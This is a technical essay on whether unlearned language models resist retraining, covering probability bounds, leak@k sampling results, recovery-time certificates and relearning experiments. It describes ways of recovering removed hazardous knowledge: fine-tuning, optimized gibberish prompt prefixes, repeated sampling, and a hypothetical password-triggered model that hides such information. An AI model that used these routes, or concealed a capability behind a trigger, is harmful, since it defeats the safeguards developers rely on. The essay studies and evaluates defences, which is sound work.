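# Resistance of unlearned language models to retraining: what a strict bound on generation probability after fine-tuning would require

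## What the bound says and which choices it leaves open

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses particular knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. It began as a privacy measure that let people withdraw their data from a model already trained on it. Researchers have since applied it to large language models to remove copyrighted text, private facts, or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) defines the goal as a system that no longer shows or retains what a chosen body of text demonstrates, but performs as well as before on unrelated tasks.

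But anyone who has the model's parameters can keep training it after unlearning, and in many experiments this quickly brought the removed content back. A developer who wants to release the parameters therefore needs a guarantee that covers every model other people might make from the released one. The strict version of that guarantee is an upper bound on the probability that any such model produces the content.

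### Probability, fine-tuning and unlearning

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt $x$ it computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole continuation $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the steps,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

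where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, also called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce a loss, which for a language model is usually $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ on the training text. A loss of zero means that the model reproduces the text with certainty; a loss of 4.6 means a chance of about 1 in 100.

Fine-tuning continues training from a trained model's weights, usually on a smaller dataset. It matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users of such a model can remove any external filter, alter the weights, and share copies that the developer cannot recall.

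Unlearning usually takes the form of fine-tuning too. The developer picks a forget set $D_f$, the data whose influence should go, and a retain set $D_r$, the data whose effects should stay. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, give the standard objective:

$$\theta_u=\arg\min_\theta\big[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta;D_f)+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta;D_r)\big].$$

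The first term rewards forgetting, the second penalizes damage to everything else, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Methods differ mainly in the first term. Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget-set texts as bad answers and lowers their probability relative to the original model's. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations toward random noise on hazardous text and keeps them close to their original values on harmless text.

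Unlearned models are usually compared with a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls this the gold standard but says it is mostly out of reach for large language models, because outsiders rarely have the training data and retraining costs too much. How well the standard fits depends on the purpose of unlearning. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes privacy from content regulation. In unlearning for privacy, the forget set is a definite part of the training data, and the aim is a model indistinguishable from the retrained one. In unlearning for content regulation, the developer wants certain outputs never to appear, whatever data led to them. A ceiling on generation probability is a form of content regulation.

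### The bound

Write $\theta$ for the weights at release, $A$ for a fine-tuning procedure, and $A(\theta)$ for the weights that come out of it. $A$ is random, since fine-tuning shuffles its data and often starts some new parameters at random values. The bound then reads: for every $A$ in the fine-tuning class $F$, with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the randomness of $A$,

$$P\big(\text{output}\in C \mid x, A(\theta)\big)\le \tau\quad\text{for every prompt } x\in X.$$

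Here $C$ is the set of forbidden outputs, $X$ the set of prompts that the guarantee covers, and $\tau$ the safety threshold.

An attacker can exploit both $\beta$ and $\tau$ by trying repeatedly. If a fine-tuning run breaks the ceiling 5% of the time, 14 runs with fresh random seeds have a 51% chance of producing at least one model that breaks it. So either $\beta$ must be far below one over the number of runs an attacker could make, or $A$ must include the seed, which makes $A$ deterministic and $\beta$ zero. For $\tau$, the attacker samples more answers from the model. *Leak@k* (2025) measures the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers reveals the target information. If each answer does so independently with probability $p$, that probability is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a ceiling of 1% per answer still allows a 63% chance over 100 answers. If the attacker can recognize the right answer,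 $\tau$ has to be small compared with $1/k$.

It also matters that the bound covers "every prompt". A comment under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical unlearned model that withholds hazardous information on most prompts but gives it out when the prompt contains a password. The model would look perfect on an average over ordinary prompts. If it also resisted fine-tuning, testers without the password could not extract the information even with full access to the weights.

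### Choosing the content, the threshold and the usefulness to keep

The simplest $C$ is a single string, because its probability follows from the product above. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) proves an upper bound on this probability for the model at release. If the correct token has probability at most $\rho$ at a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the string's $T$ positions, the whole string has probability at most $\rho^{\lceil(1-\alpha)T\rceil}$. For a 100-token passage with $\rho = 1/2$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, the bound is $2^{-50}$, or about one in $10^{15}$.

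A tiny bound on the probability of one wording does not settle the probability of the content. Suppose the passage has 40 places where either of two words would do. Then $2^{40}$ versions carry the same content, and if each had the maximum probability the ceiling permits, $2^{-50}$, their total would be $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand. With 50 such places, the total could reach 1, so the ceiling would no longer limit the probability of the content.

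A wider $C$ needs a rule for deciding which outputs count. *Leak@k* uses existing metrics, such as word overlap with a reference answer, similarity of meaning, or logical entailment, which each draw the boundary in a different place. The target is even vaguer in some benchmark cases that Thaker and colleagues found, which supply no data to forget and define the target implicitly through the test questions. Barez and colleagues expect developers to need several rounds of refinement as new ways of showing a harmful capability emerge. This may be sensible engineering, but a proof needs a fixed $C$ from the start.

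A model can guess some answers correctly, so $\tau$ cannot be set below the rate expected by chance. WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, has four options per question, so a model with no knowledge scores about 25%. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, which a random guess gets right half the time. A very small $\tau$ makes sense for long content that a model would not produce by luck, such as a laboratory protocol. For short facts, the bound has to apply to the excess over chance.

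The bound also leaves open how useful the model must remain. A model that outputs only blanks satisfies the bound at release, so the guarantee needs a second condition, such as a limit on how far a score of general ability may fall. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) calls this condition stability and adds another, trainability, which requires that harmless fine-tuning still work in about the same number of steps as before. The paper treats trainability as optional because a defence without it would still protect against harmful fine-tuning, but it warns that users would then have innocent reasons to undo the defence. Whether to require trainability considerably affects the choice of $F$.

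### Content that arrives in the prompt

$X$ cannot contain every possible prompt, because someone can paste the forbidden text into a prompt and ask for a copy, and any useful model will copy it. Shumailov and colleagues develop a subtler version they call ununlearning, in which a prompt teaches the model, for one conversation, something that the developer removed or that the model never learned.

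Their toy example is a model that recognizes animals from simple features. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a cat that is big and striped; a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, its features remain because the model needs them to recognize cats and zebras. A prompt that defines a tiger by those features therefore brings the concept back. Their more serious example is a prompt that describes a bomb to a model that still knows ordinary chemistry. Exact retraining without the forget set does not prevent this, since the retrained model has the same underlying knowledge.

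This argument rests on small examples, but Casper and colleagues report a similar result from an experiment. A language model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when its prompt included a textbook or scientific paper with the answer. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need content filters on top of unlearning, but users of an open-weight model can switch those filters off. A bound on what the weights produce does not stop users from supplying the content in a prompt, so $X$ has to exclude prompts that contain it.

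That line can be hard to draw because a prompt can carry information without appearing to. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined an attack that searches for a 100-token string, gibberish to a reader, that makes an unlearned model answer WMDP-bio questions again. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can encode roughly 1,500 bits. Specifying the right option for 55% of fewer than 1,300 four-way questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could hold those answers itself. To test this, they trained a small Llama model on the benchmark until it overfitted, then used that model and seven questions to optimize a prefix. The prefix raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, which they interpreted as information entering through the prompt. However, the ordinary model had never gone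 through unlearning, so part of the gain could come from knowledge it already had.

### Why the fine-tuning class needs limits

Suppose $F$ includes a procedure that trains on the forbidden text $y$. Training lowers the loss $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, and once the loss drops below $\log(1/\tau)$, the probability of $y$ exceeds $\tau$ and the bound fails. For $\tau=10^{-6}$, this threshold is 13.8 for the whole text, which a 100-token passage reaches when each token has a probability of about 0.87. To keep the bound, the developer would need a model whose loss on $y$ stays above the threshold however long anyone trains it on $y$.

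Trainability rules this out for an ordinary model. If fine-tuning can teach the model a new harmless text of the same length and kind as $y$, and $y is just another unfamiliar text to the model, then fine-tuning can also teach it $y$. Only a barrier specific to $y$ could prevent that, and the attacker could edit the weights that contain it. With a large enough budget, the attacker does not need the released weights, because $A$ can discard $\theta$ and train a new model from scratch. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* excludes that case by assuming that the attacker's budget is too small.

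Casper and colleagues also conclude from experience that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical methods can at best make harmful fine-tuning onerous. The LessWrong commenter who wrote about passwords calls good robustness hopeless against an attacker with full access and decent resources. That is one person's judgement, and it does not rule out guarantees against attackers with small budgets or unsuitable data.

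A usable $F$ therefore has to list the permitted data, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning rate, the number of steps, and the parameters that may change. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) adds to this list preprocessing that rescales the weights without changing any output, since this can alter how fast fine-tuning works. Fine-tuning is only one way to tamper with a model. Casper and colleagues also list pruning (deleting weights), merging two models, quantization (storing weights at lower precision) and distillation (training a second model on the first one's outputs). A proof for $F$ covers these only if $F$ includes them.

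### Relearning and learning afresh

If $F$ excludes data that contain the content, someone has to decide which data those are. Fine-tuning can raise the probability of $C$ through relearning, where the content returns from traces that unlearning left in the weights, or through learning afresh, where the new data supply it. A victim of misuse would not care about the difference, but only relearning counts against the unlearning method.

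Researchers differ on how separate the fine-tuning data must be from the target data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) requires that the two share no items. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires that the fine-tuning data give no direct information about the test questions. Deeb and Roger go further and split a set of facts into two parts, $T$ and $V$, so that nobody could infer the facts in $V$ from those in $T$. The attacker trains the model on $T$ and the test uses only $V$, so a correct answer suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

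Keeping the two sets apart is not always enough. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model older than the TOFU benchmark of invented authors, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of those authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly. The model had seen none of the authors before fine-tuning, so it had nothing to relearn; the gain came from spurious regularities in the benchmark. This suggests giving the same data to a model that never had the content and checking whether it learns the content, which is a cleaner criterion than inspecting the data. Deeb and Roger make this a condition of their test. The criterion also works for prompts. A prompt supplies the content if a retrained reference produces the content in response.

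### Three bounds that remain possible

An absolute bound is still possible if $F$ contains only procedures whose data do not teach the content. These procedures must leave the retrained reference $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ below some level $\tau_0 < \tau$, and the released model must stay below $\tau$ after every procedure in $F$. This version is closest to the original promise, and it would cover an ordinary user who fine-tunes on harmless data and accidentally restores old content. It does not protect against someone who fine-tunes on the forbidden text. It also depends on a reference that usually nobody can train for a large model, so in practice the developer must argue from the fine-tuning data that they teach nothing relevant.

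A relative bound keeps the teaching data in $F$ and changes the right-hand side:

$$P\big(C\mid x,A(\theta)\big)\le P\big(C\mid x,A(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big)+\Delta.$$

If fine-tuning on the data teaches a model the content, both sides of the relative bound rise. A released model with the same distribution as the reference satisfies the bound with $\Delta=0$. Certified unlearning relaxes that equality by two small allowances, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ (*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, 2025). The relative bound sets no absolute ceiling on generation probability, so if the reference learns the content within fifty steps, the unlearned model may too.

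The reference has to receive the same fine-tuning, because it can also recover the removed content. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) shows this for knowledge-graph embeddings, which rank simple facts of the form "entity, relation, entity" and are much smaller and more regular than language models. Facts in a graph help to predict one another, so a model retrained without some of them partly infers them again as training continues. The paper defines leakage as the rise in the forgotten facts' ranking when the released model is trained further, minus the same rise in the reference. Because leakage compares only the rises, a released model that starts out ranking the facts too high can have zero leakage and still end above the reference. A relative bound on the final probability would therefore have to combine leakage with the gap between the two models at release.

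The remaining option is to accept that the content can return and to bound how long this takes. Rosati and colleagues define recovery time as a hitting time, the first step at which a quantity crosses a line. For weights $\theta_t$ after $t$ steps of attack $A$, and average loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the attacker's dataset,

$$T_\epsilon(\theta;A)=\inf\{t\ge 0:\ \mathbb{E}_A[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)]\le\epsilon\},$$

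with the value infinity if the loss never gets there. A certificate is then a proved lower bound on $T_\epsilon$. If it covers a single attack, they name it attack-relative; if it holds for the fastest attack in a stated family, robust. They also prove that no such certificate can rest on the amount of information left in the model at release.

A recovery time means very little unless the family caps the learning rate, as a model with one weight shows. Suppose the weight starts at 0, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared distance between them, which starts at 0.5. Each step with learning rate $\gamma$ multiplies the loss by $(1-\gamma)^2$. Reducing the loss to 0.005 takes 22 steps at a rate of 0.1, 4 steps at 0.5, and one step at 1.

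Recovery time does not translate directly into generation probability either. For one text and one run, a loss above $\log(1/\tau)$ means a probability below $\tau$. But the definition averages loss over the dataset, so a model could reproduce one text perfectly while the loss on the others keeps the average high. It also averages over the attacker's random choices, so the loss could fall below the threshold in some runs. Finally, it scores only exact wordings, so it does not cover other wordings of the same content. A recovery-time certificate would have to close all of these gaps to imply the bound for a limited number of steps.

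The number of fine-tuning steps is also a rough measure of cost. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Deeb and Roger object that recovery time alone lacks a baseline, so it can't show whether the information was removed or only hidden. This is a fair objection to using recovery time as evidence of removal, but it has less force against a safety guarantee, where the attacker's cost is what matters.

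### Published versions of the requirement

Few papers state a bound explicitly. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% evaluate with fixed forget and retain questions. They add that most unlearning papers do not say what kind of attacker the result should withstand. The papers that do state a bound differ in what they bound and in how they treat the worst case.

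| Statement | What it limits | Fine-tuning covered | Worst case or average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, strong resistance | Harmfulness score on a dataset | Supervised training on harmful data | Every step; score for the dataset as a whole |
| Deeb and Roger | Accuracy on held-out facts | Any attack using other facts of the same kind | Worst attack, average over splits |
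| Fazel and colleagues | Gain in ranking beyond the reference | Random sets of true facts | Average |
| Rosati and colleagues | Steps until the expected loss falls to $\epsilon$ | A stated family of attacks | Fastest attack, average over its randomness |

Strong resistance is the closest condition to the bound. It requires a harmfulness score $f$ to stay at or below a threshold $\phi$ at every training step $t$, which *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* describes as protection against an unlimited number of steps. Because the attacker trains on harmful data, this requirement conflicts directly with trainability. The paper suggests meeting it cryptographically, with weights that nobody can modify without authorization, but this is poorly suited to a model that anyone may download and modify. The paper's weaker alternative requires only that crossing $\phi$ take at least a set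 number of steps. *Representation Noising* (2024), which builds on the same conditions, defines resistance only in this weaker sense and aims to make the smallest number of steps to a successful attack as large as possible.

Deeb and Roger require the developer to find the unlearning method that minimizes the accuracy reached by the best attack. Because they set no threshold, their requirement can be used to pick the best available method but not to judge whether that method is good enough.

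Yan and colleagues measure resistance by the relearn margin, the size of the smallest change to the weights that lets an attack succeed. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and gradient norms of at most $G$, $t$ steps move the weights by at most $\eta G t$, so an attack on a model with margin $m$ needs at least $m/(\eta G)$ steps. Their method tries to enlarge the margin by making the forgetting loss flatter around the released weights. A certificate would also need a proved value for $m$, which means showing that no weights within that distance let the attack succeed, in a space with billions of dimensions.

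## Why a low probability at release is not enough

The bound limits what a model produces after fine-tuning, but tests of unlearning mostly examine the released weights. Many check only one answer per question, generated by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. A model can pass such a test and still have a sizeable probability of producing the unlearned content. Even when that probability is tiny, it is a poor guide to how a few training steps will change it.

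### What greedy decoding misses

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example from ordinary memorization in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. They prompted the open language model Pythia 12B with 50 tokens of a text from its training data and compared the output with the text's next 50 tokens. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right. The correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and diverged from the text. With the correct 37th token in place, every later token ranked first. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step therefore reproduced the whole passage with probability 16.2%, or about once in six tries.

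*Leak@k* looks for the same effect in unlearned models. Let $S$ be a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the forgotten content an answer reveals. The metric is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ independent answers:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\Big].$$

With a yes-or-no score, this is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers leaks. To estimate it with less noise, the paper draws $n=200$ answers per question and averages over every subset of size $k$. If $c$ of the $n$ answers leak, the yes-or-no estimate is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. At $k=128$, one leaking answer in 200 gives an estimate of 0.64, and none gives 0.

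The experiments cover three benchmarks, each with its own model:

- **TOFU:** Llama 3.2 1B, first trained on facts about 200 invented authors, has to forget 20 of them. A second language model checks whether each answer implies the correct one.
- **MUSE-News:** Llama 2 7B has to forget BBC news articles. The score is the share of the correct answer's keywords that appear in the output.
- **WMDP-bio:** Zephyr 7B has to forget hazardous biology. The scores are multiple-choice accuracy and a judge model's rating of free-form answers.

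Temperature and top-p control how random the answers are. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, while top-p limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With both set to 1, the program samples from the model's own distribution $\pi_\theta$.

### How much the unlearned models leak

These are the TOFU results with both settings at 1, averaged over the 400 questions about the forgotten authors.

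| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff (gradient ascent plus training on the retain set) | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO (NPO with a different way of balancing the two losses) | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK (a parameter-efficient method) | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
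| PMC (training on the model's own preferred answers) | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 |
| RULE-GradDiff (the paper's own method) | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

For most methods, leakage rises steeply with the number of sampled answers, $k$, and the leakage rate for one answer does not reliably predict the rate for 128. For example, LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO when one answer is sampled, but more often when 128 are.

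These numbers are weaker evidence that unlearned models have not forgotten than the paper suggests, because a model can also answer correctly by chance. The retrained reference model was not trained on the authors it is asked about, yet it gives at least one correct answer in 128 tries on 62% of the questions, presumably because many answers are easy to guess, such as the genre an author writes in. NPO scores only 12 points higher, and BLUR-NPO scores lower. In one of the paper's MUSE-News examples, the question is which bus route will replace the 666 to Hel in Poland. The NPO model's greedy answer was about debris, but one of its 64 samples contained the right number, 669, as did one of the retrained model's. A threshold on leak@k therefore needs the same correction for chance as a threshold on short facts.

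An average leak rate also cannot support a bound for every prompt, because questions leak at very different rates. If every question leaked at LoUK's single-sample rate of 4.9%, 128 samples would include at least one leak 99.8% of the time. The actual figure is 60%, so some questions leak readily and others hardly ever do. With NPO, greedy decoding answers 19% of the questions correctly. Under sampling, those questions leak in only 62% of answers, while the other 81% of questions, which had looked safe, leak in 11% of answers. The two changes nearly cancel, so the average moves only from 19.0% to 20.5%.

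On MUSE-News, NPO's score rises from 0.23 with one sample to 0.94 with 128, close to the 0.97 of the model before unlearning. The WMDP-bio results are harder to interpret. RMU's accuracy rises with $k$, but a model guessing at random among four options would have a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. The free-form answers are better evidence, and they also show RMU leaking more as $k$ grows, at least with both settings at 1. NPO's accuracy stays at 26% for every $k$, but mostly because unlearning damaged the model. When the researchers added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", NPO chose it 94% of the time, and its free-form answers were often gibberish.

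Top-p affects leakage more than temperature does. On TOFU, with temperature 1 and top-p 0.2, leakage hardly grows with $k$, because such a low top-p excludes the unlikely tokens that would start a leak. A company that runs the model on its own servers can enforce this setting, but users of an open-weight model choose their own.

RULE samples 20 answers to each forget-set question, adds the leaking ones to the forget set, and unlearns again, for three rounds. On TOFU this nearly eliminates leakage without lowering the score on retained authors, whereas PMC lowers that score by about a third. But RULE's training there uses the same questions and scorer as the test. On MUSE-News, where the training and test questions do not overlap, its leak@128 is still 0.68, against 0.79 for BLUR-NPO. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, so I'd treat the TOFU result as a best case.

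### What bounds from sampling cover

An estimate of zero leakage does not prove that the probability is zero. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, turn samples into upper bounds that hold with a chosen confidence $1-\alpha$. For a yes-or-no score with $S_n$ leaks in $n$ answers, they use the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard confidence limit for a proportion:

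$$p\le B(1-\alpha;\,S_n+1,\,n-S_n),$$

where $B(q;a,b)$ is the $q$-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. With no leaks at all, this simplifies to $1-\alpha^{1/n}$. Their experiments use 1,024 answers and 99% confidence, so a clean record shows only that each answer leaks with probability below 0.45%. For the 200 answers per question in *Leak@k*, the limit is 2.3%. A question with an estimated leak@128 of zero could therefore still have a true value as high as 95%.

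For a graded score, they bound the probability that an answer reveals more than a fraction $x$ of the content:

$$P(S>x)\le 1-F_n(x)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $F_n(x)$ is the share of sampled answers that score at most $x$. The square root is 4.7% at their settings, so this bound can never go lower than that, however clean the samples. Two further bounds limit the mean and the standard deviation of the score.

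One study applied the yes-or-no bound to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the knowledge was gone. But for 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the probability of a leaking answer exceeded 10%, which requires roughly 80 leaking answers out of 1,024.

Each bound covers one prompt, one set of weights and one way of sampling. Scholten and colleagues list the fixed prompts as a limitation. The 99% confidence level applies to each prompt separately, so about one bound in 100 could fail. Covering 100 prompts at once with 99% confidence requires $\alpha=0.0001$ for each, which doubles the bound for a clean record to 0.9%. The experiments used top-p 0.9, which can remove an unlikely first token, so the bounds do not apply to a user who samples with top-p 1.

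The samples come from the released model $\theta$, so they bound $P(C\mid x,\theta)$ but not $P(C\mid x,A(\theta))$, the probability after fine-tuning. Testing a fine-tuned model requires new samples from that model, and the resulting bound applies only to it.

### Small probabilities over many samples and many tokens

Suppose a forbidden output has a one-in-a-million probability of appearing in each sample. The probability that it appears in a test of 200 samples is about 0.02%. Over a million samples, the probability that it appears at least once is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^6}\approx 0.63$, about the same as for an output with probability 1% over 100 samples.

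*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this gap between small tests and large-scale use. It measures how the highest probabilities of bad behaviour grow as the number of test queries grows, then extrapolates, for example from 1,000 queries to 100,000. Showing by sampling alone that the probability of bad behaviour on a single prompt is below one in a million, with 99% confidence, would take about 4.6 million answers without that behaviour. Sampling is unnecessary for a known string. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes how to compute the exact probability of that wording by running the model over the text once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

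An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes to each token can change it greatly. An answer of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has probability $0.5^{20}\approx 9.5\times10^{-7}$, just under one in a million. At 0.6 per token, the answer is 38 times as likely. At 0.9 per token, which is less than double the original 0.5, its probability is 0.12, or about one in eight.

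The same total can also come from one unlikely token. If the first token has probability $1.2\times10^{-6}$ and the other 19 each have probability 0.99, the answer again has a probability of about one in a million. Fine-tuning has to raise only the first token's probability, and raising it to 0.5 makes the answer 41% likely. A user who types that first token as the start of the answer gets the rest 83% of the time without any fine-tuning.

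*Leak@k* contains a milder real case. The forgotten fact was the £45.50 price of a driving test in Northern Ireland. In the leaking answers, the probability was 0.18 for the first digit after the pound sign and had risen to 0.86 by the last digit. Just two of the 500 samples leaked, so this case only illustrates the pattern.

### The same probability at release, but different speeds

Consider a model with one adjustable weight $w$ and a fixed scale $s$, which produces the forbidden output with probability

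$$p=\text{sigmoid}(sw)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-sw}}.$$

One version has $s=1$ and $w=-13.8$; another has $s=10$ and $w=-1.38$. Both have $p=10^{-6}$, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. An attacker now raises $\log p$ by gradient ascent with step size 0.1. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $s(1-p)$, so each step changes $sw$ by

$$0.1\,s^2(1-p).$$

For $p$ to reach $10^{-3}$, $sw$ must rise from $-13.8$ to $-6.9$. With $s=1$, $sw$ rises by about 0.1 per step and passes $-6.9$ after 70 steps. With $s=10$, a single step raises $sw$ by about 10, which brings $p$ to 2.2%.

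Starting lower helps much less than it might seem. If both models started at $10^{-12}$, a million times lower, the first would need 138 more steps and the second only two more. Capping the learning rate is not enough either, because the effect of a cap depends on $s$. The second model's probability rises exactly as fast at a rate of 0.001 as the first's does at 0.1.

Real language models can also have nearly identical outputs but relearn at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues rescaled the attention weights of a small unlearned BERT model without changing its outputs, and recovery took 25 steps instead of 280. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model that knew Korean to match the outputs of one that had never seen it. The outputs matched almost perfectly, but the first model relearned Korean much faster than the second learned it. In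 *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), training directly on a secret that had been edited out of a model raised the secret's probability above 0.90 within one to three steps, depending on which weights the edit had changed.

The ranking of unlearning methods at release can also change after fine-tuning. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) scored, out of 100, how closely models' continuations of forgotten news articles matched the originals. NPO and two of its variants scored at most 0.3 at release, but about 40 after 75 fine-tuning steps on a small part of the forget set. The paper's own method scored 0.9 at release and rose to only 27.

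Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) tested this more broadly in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, on a pool of 150 unlearned models. They took the models that counted as unlearned by the probability of the correct answer, trained them for one pass over the forget set, and compared the change in that probability with the change in a retrained reference. Equal changes would score 1. The average score was 0.642, which for a single model would mean one probability changed about twice as much as the other.

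The probability at release is therefore only a starting height. Call it $p_0$, and suppose that no step allowed by the fine-tuning class can raise $\log p$ by more than $g$. After $t$ steps, $\log p$ is at most $\log p_0+gt$, so the probability stays below $\tau$ for as long as

$$t\le\frac{\log(\tau/p_0)}{g}.$$

For $p_0=10^{-6}$ and $\tau=10^{-3}$, the numerator is 6.9. A limit of $g=0.1$ then guarantees 69 steps, while $g=10$ guarantees none. Measurements at release can supply $p_0$, but the limit $g$ has to hold at every set of weights that fine-tuning can reach along the way.

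## Facts that return when a model is fine-tuned on something else

In most experiments on language models, forbidden content came back after fine-tuning on data that contained nothing about it, sometimes after a few dozen training steps. The probability of that content can therefore rise even when the fine-tuning class excludes all data about it and no example directly trains the model to produce it.

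### Unlearning all the facts, then retraining on some

Deeb and Roger consider a fact removed if the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way had the model first been trained on a different answer. For an answer $Y$, trained weights $\theta$ and an unlearning method $U$, this means that the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ is zero. Calculating this for a large model is impractical, so they estimate it with an attack.

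The attack uses their split of independent facts into $T$ and $V$. After the model unlearns both sets, the attack retrains it on $T$ and tests it on $V$. If unlearning only taught the model to withhold the facts, retraining it to answer questions about $T$ should also make it less likely to withhold the facts in $V$. If unlearning erased the facts, retraining on $T$ should not help the model answer questions about $V$.

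They used four datasets:

- **Years:** the dates of major events of the 20th century.
- **MMLU:** questions from a broad academic exam, sorted into ten subject areas with little overlap. Four areas form $T$, one forms $V$, and the other five serve as the retain set.
- **WMDP-Deduped:** 785 questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The researchers cut them down from 3,260 by dropping near-duplicates and questions that test a skill.
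- **Random Birthdays:** invented names with random birth years. No model could know these, so the researchers first taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

In each case $T$ had 628 questions and $V$ had 157. The main model was Llama 3 8B, and the unlearning methods were gradient difference (GradDiff), RMU, and training on incorrect answers stated as facts. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a model could not pass just by losing its ability to handle one format. The main results cover models whose accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5%. Retraining took at most six passes through $T$, and the researchers reported the best result from several learning rates.

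They measure the outcome by the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining on }T}.$$

Retraining the original model as well controls for any gain from practice with the question format. For the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate exceeded 88% with every method. This rate somewhat overstates the attack's success because it includes lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge had still survived. For example, if the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 53%, which is 79% of the original's margin over guessing.

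Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, but retraining still recovered most of the forgotten dates. The need to preserve other abilities therefore does not explain why the methods failed to remove the facts.

They also checked that the attack can recover knowledge that is definitely still in the model. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, which left the facts in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays but stayed at 82% on the others, so the unlearning had suppressed particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

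A high recovery rate is strong evidence that removal failed. A low rate is weaker evidence that removal succeeded, because the attack could miss facts if a method hid each one in a separate part of the model.

### The corrected result for random birthdays

An early version of the paper reported that the random birthdays also returned. A reviewer's question led the researchers to discover that their dataset gave some names more than one birthday. Once they removed the duplicates, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers.

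A recovery rate below 35% is close to complete removal in this test. The original model's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the unlearned model answered fewer than 35% of the questions correctly. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% at best after the same retraining, and the sampling error is up to 5.5 points.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts in relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. This explanation is tentative because they tested only one dataset of facts taught by fine-tuning. If it is correct, success on benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach their facts by fine-tuning, may overstate how well the same method would remove hazardous knowledge that a model learned in pretraining.

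### Recovery from a handful of examples

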